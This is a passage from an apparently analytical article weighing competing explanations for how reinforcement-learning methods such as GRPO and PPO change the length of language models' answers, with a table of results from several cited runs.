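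Yu and colleagues found that changing the reward could make answers to questions about sound recordings grow or shrink. When they removed the length penalty from their method, length grew without limit but correctness did not rise to match. With plain GRPO, length collapsed almost to zero, and with their full reward it stayed stable.

### What each explanation predicts

If dividing the loss by response length caused most growth, it should lengthen wrong answers even when a model is only learning to format them. The way the loss averages over tokens should also largely determine which way length moves. It doesn't:

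| Run | Averaging | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Sequence-mean | Median fell | 0.487 to 0.900 |
| Chung and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Constant divisor | About 1,100 to 600 | 30.2% to 79.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Token-mean | Little change | 37.2% to 59.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Token-mean | About 300 to over 1,200 | 11.3% to 29.2% |

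Nine of Zeng and colleagues' ten models wrote longer answers even though the loss gave every token equal weight. Plesner and colleagues divided the loss by answer length, and their models wrote shorter answers. That doesn't rule out a length bias in their runs, because the division also favours short correct answers, and most answers were correct by the end. A better test would be whether the remaining wrong answers got longer, but that can't be determined from the medians they report. The vision model in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also wrote progressively shorter answers under GSPO, whose gradient contains the same division.

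Penalizing wrong answers should lengthen responses when most attempts fail. Tang and colleagues' model was wrong 70% of the time at first, yet its responses got shorter. However, half of those failures had hit the token cap, so they contained no end token to penalize. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* concludes from PPO runs that loss minimization is the main cause of longer responses. Tang and colleagues' GRPO runs show that minimizing a loss can also shorten responses, though they don't test that paper's theorem about PPO.

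The token cap better explains the drop in length in Tang and colleagues' run. A cap should shorten answers when many responses hit the limit and others succeed within it. On hard problems, many of Mistral-7B's responses hit the limit, but the model produced almost no correct answers, so responses that ran too long scored no worse, or only slightly worse, than the rest of their group.

If a reward for correct answers drives length, answers should grow when models stop too soon, shrink when they fail by rambling, and stay about the same length when extra steps don't help. This explanation can be made to fit all the runs here, which is a weakness as well as a strength. To predict how length will change, researchers would have to measure before training whether longer answers to the same problem do better. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this for log-probability rewards, and length changed in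 the direction their measurements implied.

If an inherited habit explains longer answers, training should lengthen them when the prompt suppresses the habit, and leave their length unchanged when the model lacks the habit or already shows it fully. Qwen3-8B's answers, which were full of "But wait", became shorter, so the explanation also has to allow for habits that training removes. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trained a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with different prompts and got results that are harder to explain. Responses grew from about 900 tokens to between 1,400 and 1,600 under one prompt, but shrank from about 1,700 to between 600 and 800 under another.

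Both GRPO and DAPO produced this split, so the averaging rule probably didn't cause it. Before training, the model's answers were longest under the second prompt, even though the paper describes that prompt as encouraging concise answers. The two lengths then crossed during training, whereas they should have converged if training only brought out the model's usual way of reasoning.
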